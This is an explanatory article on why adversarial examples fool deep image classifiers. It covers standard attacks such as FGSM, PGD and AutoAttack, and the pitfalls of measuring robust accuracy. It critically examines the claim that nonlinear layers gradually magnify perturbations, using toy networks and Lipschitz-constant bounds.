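# How the nonlinear layers of a deep network carry an input from one class to another, and why this makes adversarial examples possible

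## What are a layer's representation and an adversarial example?

A deep neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by applying many simpler functions, called layers, one after another. Deep networks began to dominate image recognition in 2012. However, someone who knows a network's inner workings can usually alter a photograph so slightly that a person still sees the same object, while the network returns a wrong class, often with high confidence. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported them in 2013.

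Researchers still dispute why adversarial examples exist. In one explanation, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) argued in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that the nonlinear steps in successive layers gradually magnify a small change to an image until the network's internal description of it belongs with the wrong class. They added that such an attack is harder if the prediction has to agree with the simple features of the first layers. Most of the experiments relevant to this claim used image classifiers from 2013 to 2024, and all the experiments rely on a few definitions.

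### Layers, representations and scores

A layer takes in a list of numbers and does two things to it. It forms weighted sums of the numbers, each with a constant added, and then passes every sum through the same fixed function, the nonlinearity or activation function. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a network this way. If h(0) is the input x, then layer ℓ computes

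h(ℓ) = σ( W(ℓ) h(ℓ−1) + b(ℓ) ),

where training sets the weights W and the constants b, and σ is the nonlinearity. After the last of these layers, number L, comes one more weighted sum with no nonlinearity behind it:

z = W(L+1) h(L) + b(L+1).

The list h(ℓ) is the representation of x at layer ℓ, and each number in it is the output of one unit. In the networks that Papernot and McDaniel used, the first layers output tens of thousands of numbers per image. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, in which each unit sums over a small patch of the image and units at different positions share their weights, but the formula is the same.

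The most common nonlinearity is ReLU, σ(t) = max(t, 0), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinearity between them, two layers would compute W(2)(W(1)x + b(1)) + b(2), which multiplies out to a single weighted sum of x plus a constant. The same is true of a hundred layers, so depth adds to what a network can compute only because of the nonlinearity.

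The final list z holds one score, or logit, for each class, and the network returns the class with the highest score. The softmax usually then turns the scores into probabilities, p(j) = exp(z(j)) / Σ exp(z(i)), without changing their order. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where the top two scores tie, making the margin zero. Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger without moving the boundary, so the margin is not a measure of an input's distance from the boundary. Petersen and Zech use the similar term "decision margin" for that distance.

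A toy network illustrates all of this. Its input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its only hidden layer has a unit A that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a unit B that computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The score for each class, A or B, is three times the output of the unit with the same letter. For the input (0.6, 0.5), the weighted sums are 0.1 and −0.1, the representation is (0.1, 0), and the scores are 0.3 and 0, so the network returns class A with a margin of 0.3. Lowering x₁ by 0.06 and raising x₂ by 0.06 changes the sums to −0.02 and 0.02. Unit A now outputs 0 and unit B outputs 0.02, so the representation is (0, 0.02) and the network returns class B.

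In a real image classifier, a unit in the first layer receives only a small patch of pixels, so it can respond to little more than an edge or a colour. Units in later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones over larger and larger parts of the image. Papernot and McDaniel describe the usual progression as going from geometric shapes and colours to parts of objects, and then to the class itself. By the last hidden layer, the representations of images in the same class are close enough together for a weighted sum to tell the classes apart. This progression is a tendency, and there is no sharp line between early and late layers.

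### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Petersen and Zech define an input x′ as an adversarial example to x if it lies within a stated distance of x, if x and x′ truly belong to the same class, and if the classifier gets x right and x′ wrong. The true class is the one a person would assign. This is awkward to check for thousands of images, so experimenters generally assume that x and x′ share a true class and choose a distance small enough to make that assumption safe. For instance, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) counts any misclassified input within the permitted distance as an adversarial example.

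The distance is the size of the perturbation δ = x′ − x, usually measured by its l2 or l-infinity norm. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. In the toy network, the perturbation has an l-infinity norm of 0.06 and an l2 norm of about 0.085.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which experimenters divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. An l-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, so a mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. This limit is common for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and if every number changes by the full 8/255,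 the l2 norm of the perturbation is about 1.74. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the same limit allows an l2 norm of about 12. A perturbation can thus be tiny in every coordinate and still have a large l2 norm, and figures under different norms or on different datasets are not directly comparable.

### The standard attacks

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, commonly the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Most attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust the input to raise that loss. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels in the same way that training computes it with respect to the weights. This requires full access to the network, and an attack with such access is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs.

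The simplest recipe takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

The method in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" changes every pixel value by the full permitted amount ε, in the direction that the gradient indicates will increase the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no perturbation within the same l-infinity limit could increase it more. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 made one of the paper's networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images. That limit is large, but according to the paper, MNIST pixels are close to black or white and people can still read the altered digits easily.

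A network's loss is not linear over the whole permitted range, so it helps to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. The basic iterative method (BIM), described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), does this and clips the result after every step so that it stays within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, usually begun from a random point inside the permitted range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as a sign that no method based on gradients alone would do much better. Later results were less favorable to PGD, at least in its usual form with a fixed step size.

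Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, published in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it, with no preset limit on the size of the change. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that falls to zero once the wrong class has the higher score. Using scores instead of softmax probabilities in the penalty makes the search easier. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), the attack finds smaller perturbations than earlier attacks.

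AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from differences between scores. The remaining two are FAB, a white-box attack that looks for a minimal change, and Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients.

### Robust accuracy, and how it misleads

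Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated limit. The measured figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% on CIFAR-10 against attackers with full access to their network, and 64% against attackers who had to transfer examples made on another network. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it gave a lower figure than the original papers for all but two, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models.

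The networks behind the 46% and 64% had gone through adversarial training, in which each round of training first attacks the network in its current state and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting examples. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum,

min over weights of the average of [ max over permitted δ of loss(x + δ) ],

with PGD as a practical stand-in for the inner maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, and the error rate of their MNIST network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

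Part of such a gain can be illusory. Wiyatno and colleagues describe experiments on larger networks with FGSM training, in which an attack that took a small random step before following the gradient succeeded more often than plain FGSM. The random step should not help if the gradient at the original image points in a good direction for the attack. Training had caused gradient masking: it had bent the loss surface close to the image, so the gradient there pointed in a poor direction for the attack even though adversarial examples remained nearby.

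Croce and Hein give an even plainer case. When a network's scores are very large, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD work again without changing any of the network's decisions.

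Defences therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. One example is defensive distillation, which retrains a network in a way that happens to inflate the inputs to its softmax. Existing attacks failed against it. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled those inputs back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The network then assigned the class they chose to 96.4% of MNIST images, with 4.7% of the pixels altered on average. Adaptive attacks are still needed alongside AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein propose only as a minimal test. For example, a defence that inspects hidden layers needs to be tested with an attack that also targets the inspection, and AutoAttack targets only the final scores.

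### Reading a class off a hidden layer

Only the network's output layer has one number per class. A hidden layer's representation is a list of unit outputs without class labels, so we can only say that it is in the class "panda" if we have a readout, which is a rule that assigns a class to a representation.

Papernot and McDaniel classified each layer's representation by a vote of its nearest neighbours. They ran every training image through the trained network and stored its representation at each layer along with its label. For a new image, they found the 75 training images with the most similar representations at each layer and counted their labels. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two representations, treated as vectors, which ignores their magnitudes. If 70 of the 75 neighbours at some layer are pandas, the representation there counts as a panda. The rule needs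 no further training, and anyone can inspect the neighbours.

The other common readout is a linear classifier, often called a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network and trains one weighted sum per class on the representations of a single layer. The probe predicts the class with the highest sum. The network's own final step is the same kind of readout, applied to the last hidden layer.

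The two rules can assign different classes to the same representation. Suppose some units in a layer have large outputs that mostly track brightness, while a few units with small outputs separate cats from dogs cleanly. A linear classifier can put nearly all its weight on those few units, but the neighbour vote will mostly match images by brightness. A perturbation that shifts only those few units may then change the linear classifier's output from cat to dog and leave the neighbours much as they were, so the layer at which the class changes depends partly on the choice of rule. Early layers also do not separate the classes very well, and a readout there can misclassify many unaltered images. If it misclassifies an adversarial example, that means little without knowing its error rate on unaltered images.

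## What does it mean for layers to change an input's class gradually?

Papernot and McDaniel's explanation combines two older ideas, that small changes grow as they pass through a deep network and that nonlinearity causes adversarial examples. Both date back to the paper that first reported such examples in deep networks, although people often misstate its position on nonlinearity.

### The discovery of 2013

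Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a class of their choice. They wanted the perturbation r with the smallest l2 norm such that the network puts x + r in class l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Finding it exactly is hard, so they minimised

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

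with a standard optimiser and adjusted the constant c until the result fell in class l.

The search succeeded for every image tested. The networks included small MNIST classifiers, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from YouTube images, and AlexNet, a 2012 classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet. AlexNet labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value, which is less than two steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Random noise caused far fewer errors. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

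The examples also sometimes fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained networks on each half. Examples made for a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other 5.9% of the time, and 43% of the time when they enlarged the distortion to 0.1. Random noise of that size fooled the network 2.7% of the time.

The paper mentions a "deep stack of non-linear layers" as part of an argument about why deep networks generalise well. In that argument, the stack lets a network recognise an object from a new viewpoint, even though the new image has little in common with any training image pixel by pixel. Adversarial examples refuted the argument's assumption that the network also behaves well very close to its training images.

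Szegedy and colleagues tentatively explained adversarial inputs by comparing them to the rational numbers, which lie in every interval although a number drawn at random is almost never rational. Adversarial inputs would then lie near virtually every image but almost never turn up in a test set. The researchers said they did not know how common such inputs are. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. These limits depend largely on the weights, because ReLU cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

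A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that "speculative explanations" had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with too little regularisation, and argued that the cause was nearly the opposite. The 2013 results had already given a reason to doubt the nonlinear explanation. It took an average distortion of 0.062 to make a linear softmax classifier on MNIST, with no hidden layers, misclassify every training image. For two networks with two nonlinear hidden layers, it took 0.058 and 0.065. The linear classifier was much worse on clean test images (7.4% error against about 1.6%) but about as easy to fool. AlexNet's distortion was roughly ten times smaller, but its images were also far larger, so we can't tell from this comparison how much depth or nonlinearity contributed.

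### The claim of 2018

Five years after the discovery, Papernot and McDaniel wrote that small perturbations can change a network's output "because they are gradually magnified by non-linearities successively applied by each layer". They illustrated this with a drawing of an altered panda image whose nearest training images change from pandas to school buses as it passes through the network.

Papernot and McDaniel also took a network trained on traffic signs in 43 classes and counted how many different classes occurred among an image's 75 nearest neighbours at each layer. The count fell with depth for both clean and altered images, but in the lower layers it was higher for the altered ones. They interpreted this as ambiguity that builds up until the network makes a mistake.

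The measurement is suggestive, but an image can have neighbours from more classes without being on its way from the right class to the wrong one. Two of the three attacks could change every pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255 limit for small photographs, and these larger changes may explain some of the early ambiguity. The nonlinearities were present throughout, so the experiment could not separate their effect from that of the weights.

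If the neighbour vote has to support the prediction at every layer, including the early ones, an attacker can no longer rely on later layers to magnify the change. The attacker must also alter the low-level features, and Papernot and McDaniel expected this to require changes that a person would notice.

### Why some layer must make the change

Papernot and McDaniel supported this account by reasoning backwards from the output. When the last layer returns "school bus", the representation it received must have been typical of school buses. The same reasoning applies to the layer before, and so on back to the image. But if the image shows a panda, at least one layer must have turned a representation in the correct class into one that is closer to the wrong class.

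If we grant that every stage has a class, the argument is valid, because a sequence that starts with "panda" and ends with "bus" has to change at some point. But the class could change only at the last step (panda, panda, panda, bus), only at the first (panda, bus, bus, bus), or at every step (panda, dog, panda, bus).

To tell whether the change was gradual, we need a finer quantity than the class at each layer, such as the number of pandas among the 75 neighbours. Suppose the other neighbours are all buses. If the number of pandas goes 75, 60, 45, 30, 10, 0 from layer to layer, the change is gradual. If it goes 75, 75, 74, 3, 1, 0, the change is abrupt. In both cases the majority switches from pandas to buses at the fourth layer, so the two lists of classes are identical.

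The argument also doesn't depend on nonlinearity, as a small linear network shows. Each input is a pair of numbers (u, v), and each of the network's two layers doubles v and leaves u unchanged. The network returns class A if the final v is positive and class B if it is negative. The training set has one A at (1, 0.1) and one B at (0.7, −0.1). An attacker takes a test input of class A at (1, 0.05) and lowers v by 0.07. We assume that a person would still call the result an A.

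| Stage | Altered input | Distance to the A | Distance to the B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, −0.02) | 0.12 | 0.31 | A |
| Layer 1 | (1, −0.04) | 0.24 | 0.34 | A |
| Layer 2 | (1, −0.08) | 0.48 | 0.44 | B |

The perturbation grows from 0.07 to 0.14 to 0.28, the nearest neighbour changes from A to B, and the network returns B. This matches the 2018 description, except that the network has no nonlinearity. A single layer that multiplied v by four would compute the same function in one step, so whether a change counts as gradual depends partly on how the function is divided into layers. Real image classifiers need nonlinearity to classify well, and it may well contribute to their weakness, but the argument gives no reason to think so.

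### Who decides that an input is in the correct class?

The starting point is also a problem. Papernot and McDaniel write that the input is in the correct class "by definition", which is true if "class" means the one a person sees. But at a hidden layer, a readout determines the class, so to use the same definition throughout the network, we have to apply the readout to the pixels too.

This makes little difference for handwritten digits. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) reports that the single nearest neighbour in raw pixels gives the right class for 97.5% of MNIST images. MNIST was one of Papernot and McDaniel's three datasets.

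Convolutional networks classify photographs much more accurately than simple methods that compare raw pixels. Abouelnaga, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *CIFAR-10*, classified the dataset's photographs by their nearest neighbours in raw pixels and got 33.86% right, where guessing would get 10%. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, reached 37.5% on the same 3,072 pixel values. Compressing each image to its 30 main directions of variation raised the nearest-neighbour accuracy only to 41.78%. Their convolutional networks got about 93%. Andrej Karpathy (2011), in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, labelled 400 of the images himself and got about 94%.

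According to the neighbour readout, about two thirds of CIFAR-10 photographs start in the wrong class before any attack. Some will start in the class the attacker wants, so no layer has to change their class.

On clean photographs, much of what the layers do is correct the class. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, fitted a neighbour vote and two linear classifiers to each layer of a trained network, and all three became gradually more accurate on new images with depth. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) compares the class of the nearest neighbour with the network's prediction. Agreement rises from the first layer to the last, where it is about 90% on CIFAR-10 and close to 100% on MNIST.

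This allows for a kind of failure that the 2018 account leaves out. A photograph of a frog might have mostly deer as its nearest neighbours in pixel space. Normally a middle layer would move it closer to other frog photographs. An attack might succeed by preventing that correction, in which case the altered image would not be in the class "frog" at any layer.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured the timing of these corrections in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every neighbour vote agrees with the network's final answer. It is zero if the vote among pixel neighbours and all later votes agree with that answer. In one common type of network, the average depth was lowest for small pictures of clothing, higher for house numbers, and highest for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Images with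 a low prediction depth also tended to need a larger adversarial perturbation. This fits the idea that support from early layers is associated with resistance to attack, but clear, typical images might have both properties without one causing the other.

Baldock and colleagues found that the neighbour vote was less accurate just after a ReLU than just before it, and chose to measure before. Since accuracy can fall and recover within what most people would call a single layer, two experimenters could place the same change of class at different points, depending on where they measured.

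Comparing the altered image with its own original at every layer repairs the argument. If the readout gives both images the same class at the pixels, and the network gives them different classes at the output, then their classes must diverge at some layer. This version also works for photographs that the readout misclassifies at the pixels. It still doesn't show whether the divergence is gradual or what causes it.

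### Four claims to test separately

The 2018 account contains four claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

Small changes to an input grow through the layers. One can test this by comparing the size of the change at each layer with its size at the input. Raw sizes are misleading, because a layer that multiplies everything by ten also makes the perturbation ten times larger without making it more important. The growth matters only if it is large relative to the representation itself, or to the effect of a harmless change such as random noise. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes the perturbation as gradually increasing until false activations can overwhelm the real ones. Its evidence for this is pictures of layer outputs, and it attributes the growth to the layers' transformations in general.

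Nonlinearity allows the growth. The linear classifiers of 2013 show that adversarial examples can exist without it, at least on MNIST, but nonlinearity could still make deep networks more vulnerable. To find out, experimenters have to measure the effect of the activation function separately from that of the weights, or vary how nonlinear a network is and measure its robustness.

An input's class changes gradually if the change is spread over many layers. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) reports that the accuracy of nearest neighbours on adversarial images drops as the images go deeper into the network. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which covers 12 combinations of dataset and model, reports that the single largest amplification between layers often accounts for most of the total. These findings can both be true, because the first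 is about class and the second is about size. But even a smooth decline in average accuracy doesn't show that each image changes class gradually, since the average would also decline smoothly if every image switched suddenly but at a different layer. The test therefore has to follow individual images.

Early-layer features resist the change in class. This is useful only if the early representation of an altered image stays close to the original's and carries enough information about the class to contradict a wrong prediction. Raw pixels on CIFAR-10 meet the first condition almost automatically because the perturbation is small, but nearest neighbours in pixel space give the wrong class for two photographs in three. On MNIST, pixels meet both conditions, so success with digits is weak evidence about photographs. Testing whether early features are useful also requires an adaptive attack that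 targets the early layers directly.

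## How does a small change grow from layer to layer, and what do nonlinearities add?

We can follow a perturbation through a network by comparing how the network processes the original image and the altered one. Let δ(ℓ) be the difference between the two representations at layer ℓ, so that δ(0) is the perturbation itself. Both runs add the same constants b, which cancel when we subtract, so the weighted sums at layer ℓ differ by W(ℓ) δ(ℓ−1).

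ReLU then acts on each unit separately. If a unit's weighted sum is positive in both runs, ReLU leaves its difference unchanged. If the sum is negative in both runs, the unit outputs zero both times and the difference disappears. So as long as the perturbation is too small to switch any unit on or off,

δ(ℓ) = D(ℓ) W(ℓ) δ(ℓ−1),

where D(ℓ) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, describe D as a projection, because it keeps some coordinates and sets the others to zero. Applying the formula at every layer gives

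change in scores = W(L+1) D(L) W(L) ⋯ D(1) W(1) δ(0).

The product of all these matrices is the Jacobian of the network at that image. It contains the slope of every score with respect to every pixel value.

A larger perturbation will switch some units on or off, but the formula still holds if we adjust those units' entries in D. As the weighted sums move in a straight line from their original values to their altered ones, a unit that is active for 30% of the way passes on 30% of its change, so its entry in D becomes 0.3. Avant and Morgansen obtain the same result by splitting the line wherever a unit switches and adding up the changes over the segments.

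The matrix W stretches some directions more than others. The largest factor by which it stretches any direction is its spectral norm, or largest singular value. Random noise spreads over all directions, and W may stretch most of them only a little or even shrink them. An attacker who knows the weights can instead put the whole perturbation into a direction that W stretches strongly.

### An example with 100 pixels

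Suppose a network with two hidden units classifies an image of 100 pixels, all at 0.5. Unit u has a weight of +1 on half of the pixels and −1 on the other half, and adds a constant of −0.5. Unit v has a weight of 0.02 on every pixel and no constant. The score for class A is ReLU(v), and the score for class B is 4 ReLU(u). On the original image, the weighted pixels cancel in u, so u is −0.5, and v is 1. Class A scores 1 and class B scores 0, so the network returns A.

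The attacker adds 0.01 to every pixel where u has a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every other pixel. Each of these 100 changes adds 0.01 to u, which moves from −0.5 to +0.5, but the changes cancel out in v. Score B rises to 2, and the network returns B.

| Stage | Original | Altered | Size of change (l2) | Change relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | all 0.5 | half 0.51, half 0.49 | 0.1 | 2% |
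| Weighted sums (u, v) | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 89% |
| After ReLU | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 50% |
| Scores (A, B) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 2 | 200% |

The first weights enlarge the change tenfold, ReLU halves it, and the second weights enlarge it fourfold, for a total amplification of 20.

Now suppose the signs of the 100 changes are random. Most of the changes cancel in u, which typically moves by only about 0.1 and stays well below zero. Score B remains 0 and score A changes by about 0.002. u becomes positive only if at least 76 of the 100 signs match those of u's weights, and the chance of that is about one in eleven million.

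For this image, the ReLUs make the scores change less but don't make the network less vulnerable. If we remove both ReLUs, the same attack moves score B from −2 to 2, a change of 4 instead of 2, but the network still returns A before the attack and B after it. The smallest successful perturbation has an l2 norm of about 0.075 in both versions, because u has to pass 0.25 for score B to overtake score A.

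ReLU does make the attack harder to find. Unit u is inactive on the original image, so its entry in D is zero and its weights do not appear in the Jacobian. The fast gradient sign method would therefore use only the gradient through v and lower every pixel by 0.01, which reduces score A to 0.98 and leaves score B at 0. The successful perturbation has to push u across zero, and the first half of that push has no effect on either score. A real layer has thousands of units, many of them active on any given image, so the gradient usually contains directions an attacker can use.

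### ReLU never enlarges a distance

In the example, ReLU reduced the distance between the two runs from 1 to 0.5. Avant and Morgansen prove that ReLU can never increase such a distance by showing that it never increases the difference at any single unit. The difference stays the same at a unit that is active in both runs and becomes zero at a unit that is inactive in both. If a unit is active in only one run, its two sums lie on opposite sides of zero, and ReLU removes the part of the difference below zero.

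Szegedy and colleagues showed that the same is true of max pooling, a common step in image classifiers that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, report the same for most other activation functions in use at the time, including the sigmoid and tanh. A few later functions are slightly steeper. GELU, which is common in transformers, has a slope of up to about 1.13, so one application can enlarge a difference by at most about 13%.

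ReLU cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so in a ReLU network only the weights can enlarge a perturbation. Papernot and McDaniel wrote that the nonlinearities in successive layers gradually magnify a perturbation, which is false for ReLU if "magnify" refers to distance. The statement is easier to defend if it refers to whole layers, including their weights, but then the cause is no longer specifically the nonlinearity.

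### Multiplying the limits of the layers

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest amplification that it can produce for any pair of inputs. For a weighted sum, this is the spectral norm of the weights. The same rule applies to convolutions, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out. For ReLU, the constant is 1. A chain of functions can't amplify a change by more than the product of their separate constants, which gives an upper limit for the whole network:

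Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W(1)‖ · ‖W(2)‖ ⋯ ‖W(L+1)‖.

If a network can amplify changes only by a small enough factor, no adversarial example can lie close to an image. Suppose the margin is m and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most K. A perturbation of l2 norm r moves the list of scores by at most K r, and the gap between any two scores by at most √2 K r, so the class can't change while r is below m / (√2 K). In the 100-pixel network, the two spectral norms are 10 and 4, so K is their product, 40, and the margin is 1. No perturbation with a norm below about 0.018 can therefore change the class, while the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of about 0.075.

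Szegedy and colleagues calculated the limits for AlexNet's five convolutional and three fully connected layers:

| Layer | Largest possible amplification |
|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

Every limit is above 1, and multiplying them gives about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues noted that instability can arise as early as the first layer. They also warned that because these are upper limits, large values do not prove that adversarial examples exist, though small ones would rule them out.

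The individual figures in the table can't be used to rank layers by how much they contribute to the growth of a small change. In a plain ReLU network, we can double the weights and constants of one layer and halve the weights of the next without changing the function the network computes. This doubles the first layer's limit and halves the second's, so their product stays the same.

Even the product varies a lot between trained copies of one design. Scaman and Virmaux used a different set of AlexNet weights and got 36.2 million, about 46 times as much.

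*DeepDefense* (2025), which proposes a training method for more robust networks, derives a similar product from the matrices D W. It concludes that even small perturbations can grow exponentially with depth if the norms of these matrices are large. The product grows exponentially in that case, but the perturbation may not.

### Why the product overstates the growth

The product would be exact only if the first layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second layer stretches most, and so on through the network. The ReLU between two layers can only shrink or delete coordinates, so it can do little to align these directions.

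Scaman and Virmaux calculated the size of this effect for an idealised network in which each layer stretches one random direction far more than any other. Even with the pattern of active units that preserves the most stretching, each ReLU step keeps only about 1/π, or 0.32, of the stretch. A network with five weight layers has four such steps, so the product would be too high by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. Trained layers are neither random nor dominated by one direction, so the real error can differ.

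They also measured the largest amplification in small fully connected networks that they trained on artificial data with only two input numbers, where a grid search can find it almost exactly.

| Weight layers | Product of spectral norms | Largest amplification found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

From 4 layers to 10, the product grew by a factor of almost 600, while the actual maximum grew by a factor of 2.6. It makes sense that the maximum grew so little, because all four networks learned the same data, and a network that fits the data well needs roughly the slopes that the data have, whatever its depth. For a 10-layer convolutional network on MNIST, the product was 4.5 million and the largest amplification found was 108. The true maximum is probably higher than 108, since a search over hundreds of pixels can easily miss it.

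Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two weight layers, which means that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. A ReLU network acts as one linear function plus a constant within each linear region, and *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) uses the fact that the network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among these linear functions. The spectral norm of the Jacobian at any single image is therefore a lower limit on the constant.

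Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the two limits in much larger networks. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, their lower limit was the largest Jacobian norm over 200,000 ImageNet photographs. The upper limit, the product of the layers' constants, was about 40 orders of magnitude higher. This product was already around 10²⁷ before training started.

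The true value is probably near the lower limit, at least for inputs that resemble the data. In a small test with two input numbers, the lower limit was 135.8 and the product 389.1, and sampling a million points across the whole input range gave 144.2. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms into a million new inputs, and the norms less than doubled. They also found that adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images raised the lower limit only marginally. This suggests that the network is already about as steep at ordinary images as at blended or altered ones, so an attacker does not have to reach an unusually steep region.

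We therefore shouldn't expect a perturbation to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰ in ResNet-50. But an attack only needs the perturbation to grow enough to close the margin, and a factor of 20 was enough in the 100-pixel example.

Training also makes small changes grow more. When Khromov and Singh trained a fully connected network with layers of 256 units on a small one-dimensional version of MNIST, the lower limit rose by a factor of 63 during training. With 65,536 units, it rose by a factor of 40. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, both limits rose with width up to about the point where the network could just fit its training data, and then fell. Petersen and Zech give a theoretical argument that very wide networks can have moderate Lipschitz constants if their individual weights are small enough.

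### How the size of the perturbation matters

The Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all pairs of inputs, including pairs that are far apart. An attacker with a fixed limit on the perturbation starts from a particular image and can only switch on units that are close enough to zero. Avant and Morgansen used this to improve on the product. For a given image and perturbation size, they found which inactive units could become active, removed the other inactive units from the weight matrix, and took the spectral norm of what was left. For small perturbations, the result was far below the usual bound. It rose towards the full spectral norm for larger perturbations, because more units could become active.

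In the 100-pixel network, perturbations with an l2 norm below 0.05 can't activate u. Only v can change the scores, and it amplifies by at most 0.2, so the network shrinks every such perturbation. At a norm of 0.1, the largest amplification is about 20, and it would keep rising towards 40 for larger perturbations. A linear network amplifies perturbations in a given direction by the same factor whatever their size, so this kind of threshold comes from the nonlinearity.

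Measuring slopes at an image can miss a network's vulnerability to attack, because the Jacobian there describes only the linear region that contains the image. If the attack crosses into other regions, its effect also depends on the slopes in those regions.

### Absolute and relative change

Whether a change of 0.5 is large depends on the representation to which it happens. Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, therefore divide the size of the change at each layer by the size of the clean representation there:

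relative change = ‖h(ℓ) of the altered input − h(ℓ) of the original‖ / ‖h(ℓ) of the original‖.

They average this over a sample of images and mark a layer as vulnerable if its value is well above the average for all layers. The measure does not depend on a layer's scale, so doubling one layer's weights and halving the next's does not change it.

A perturbation can grow much faster relative to the image's representation than in absolute terms. In the 100-pixel network, the first layer enlarged the perturbation by a factor of 20, from 0.1 to 2, but its relative size grew by a factor of 100, from 2% to 200%. The layer also reduced the image's l2 norm from 5 to 1, because u's weights cancel on a uniform grey image and v's weights are small.

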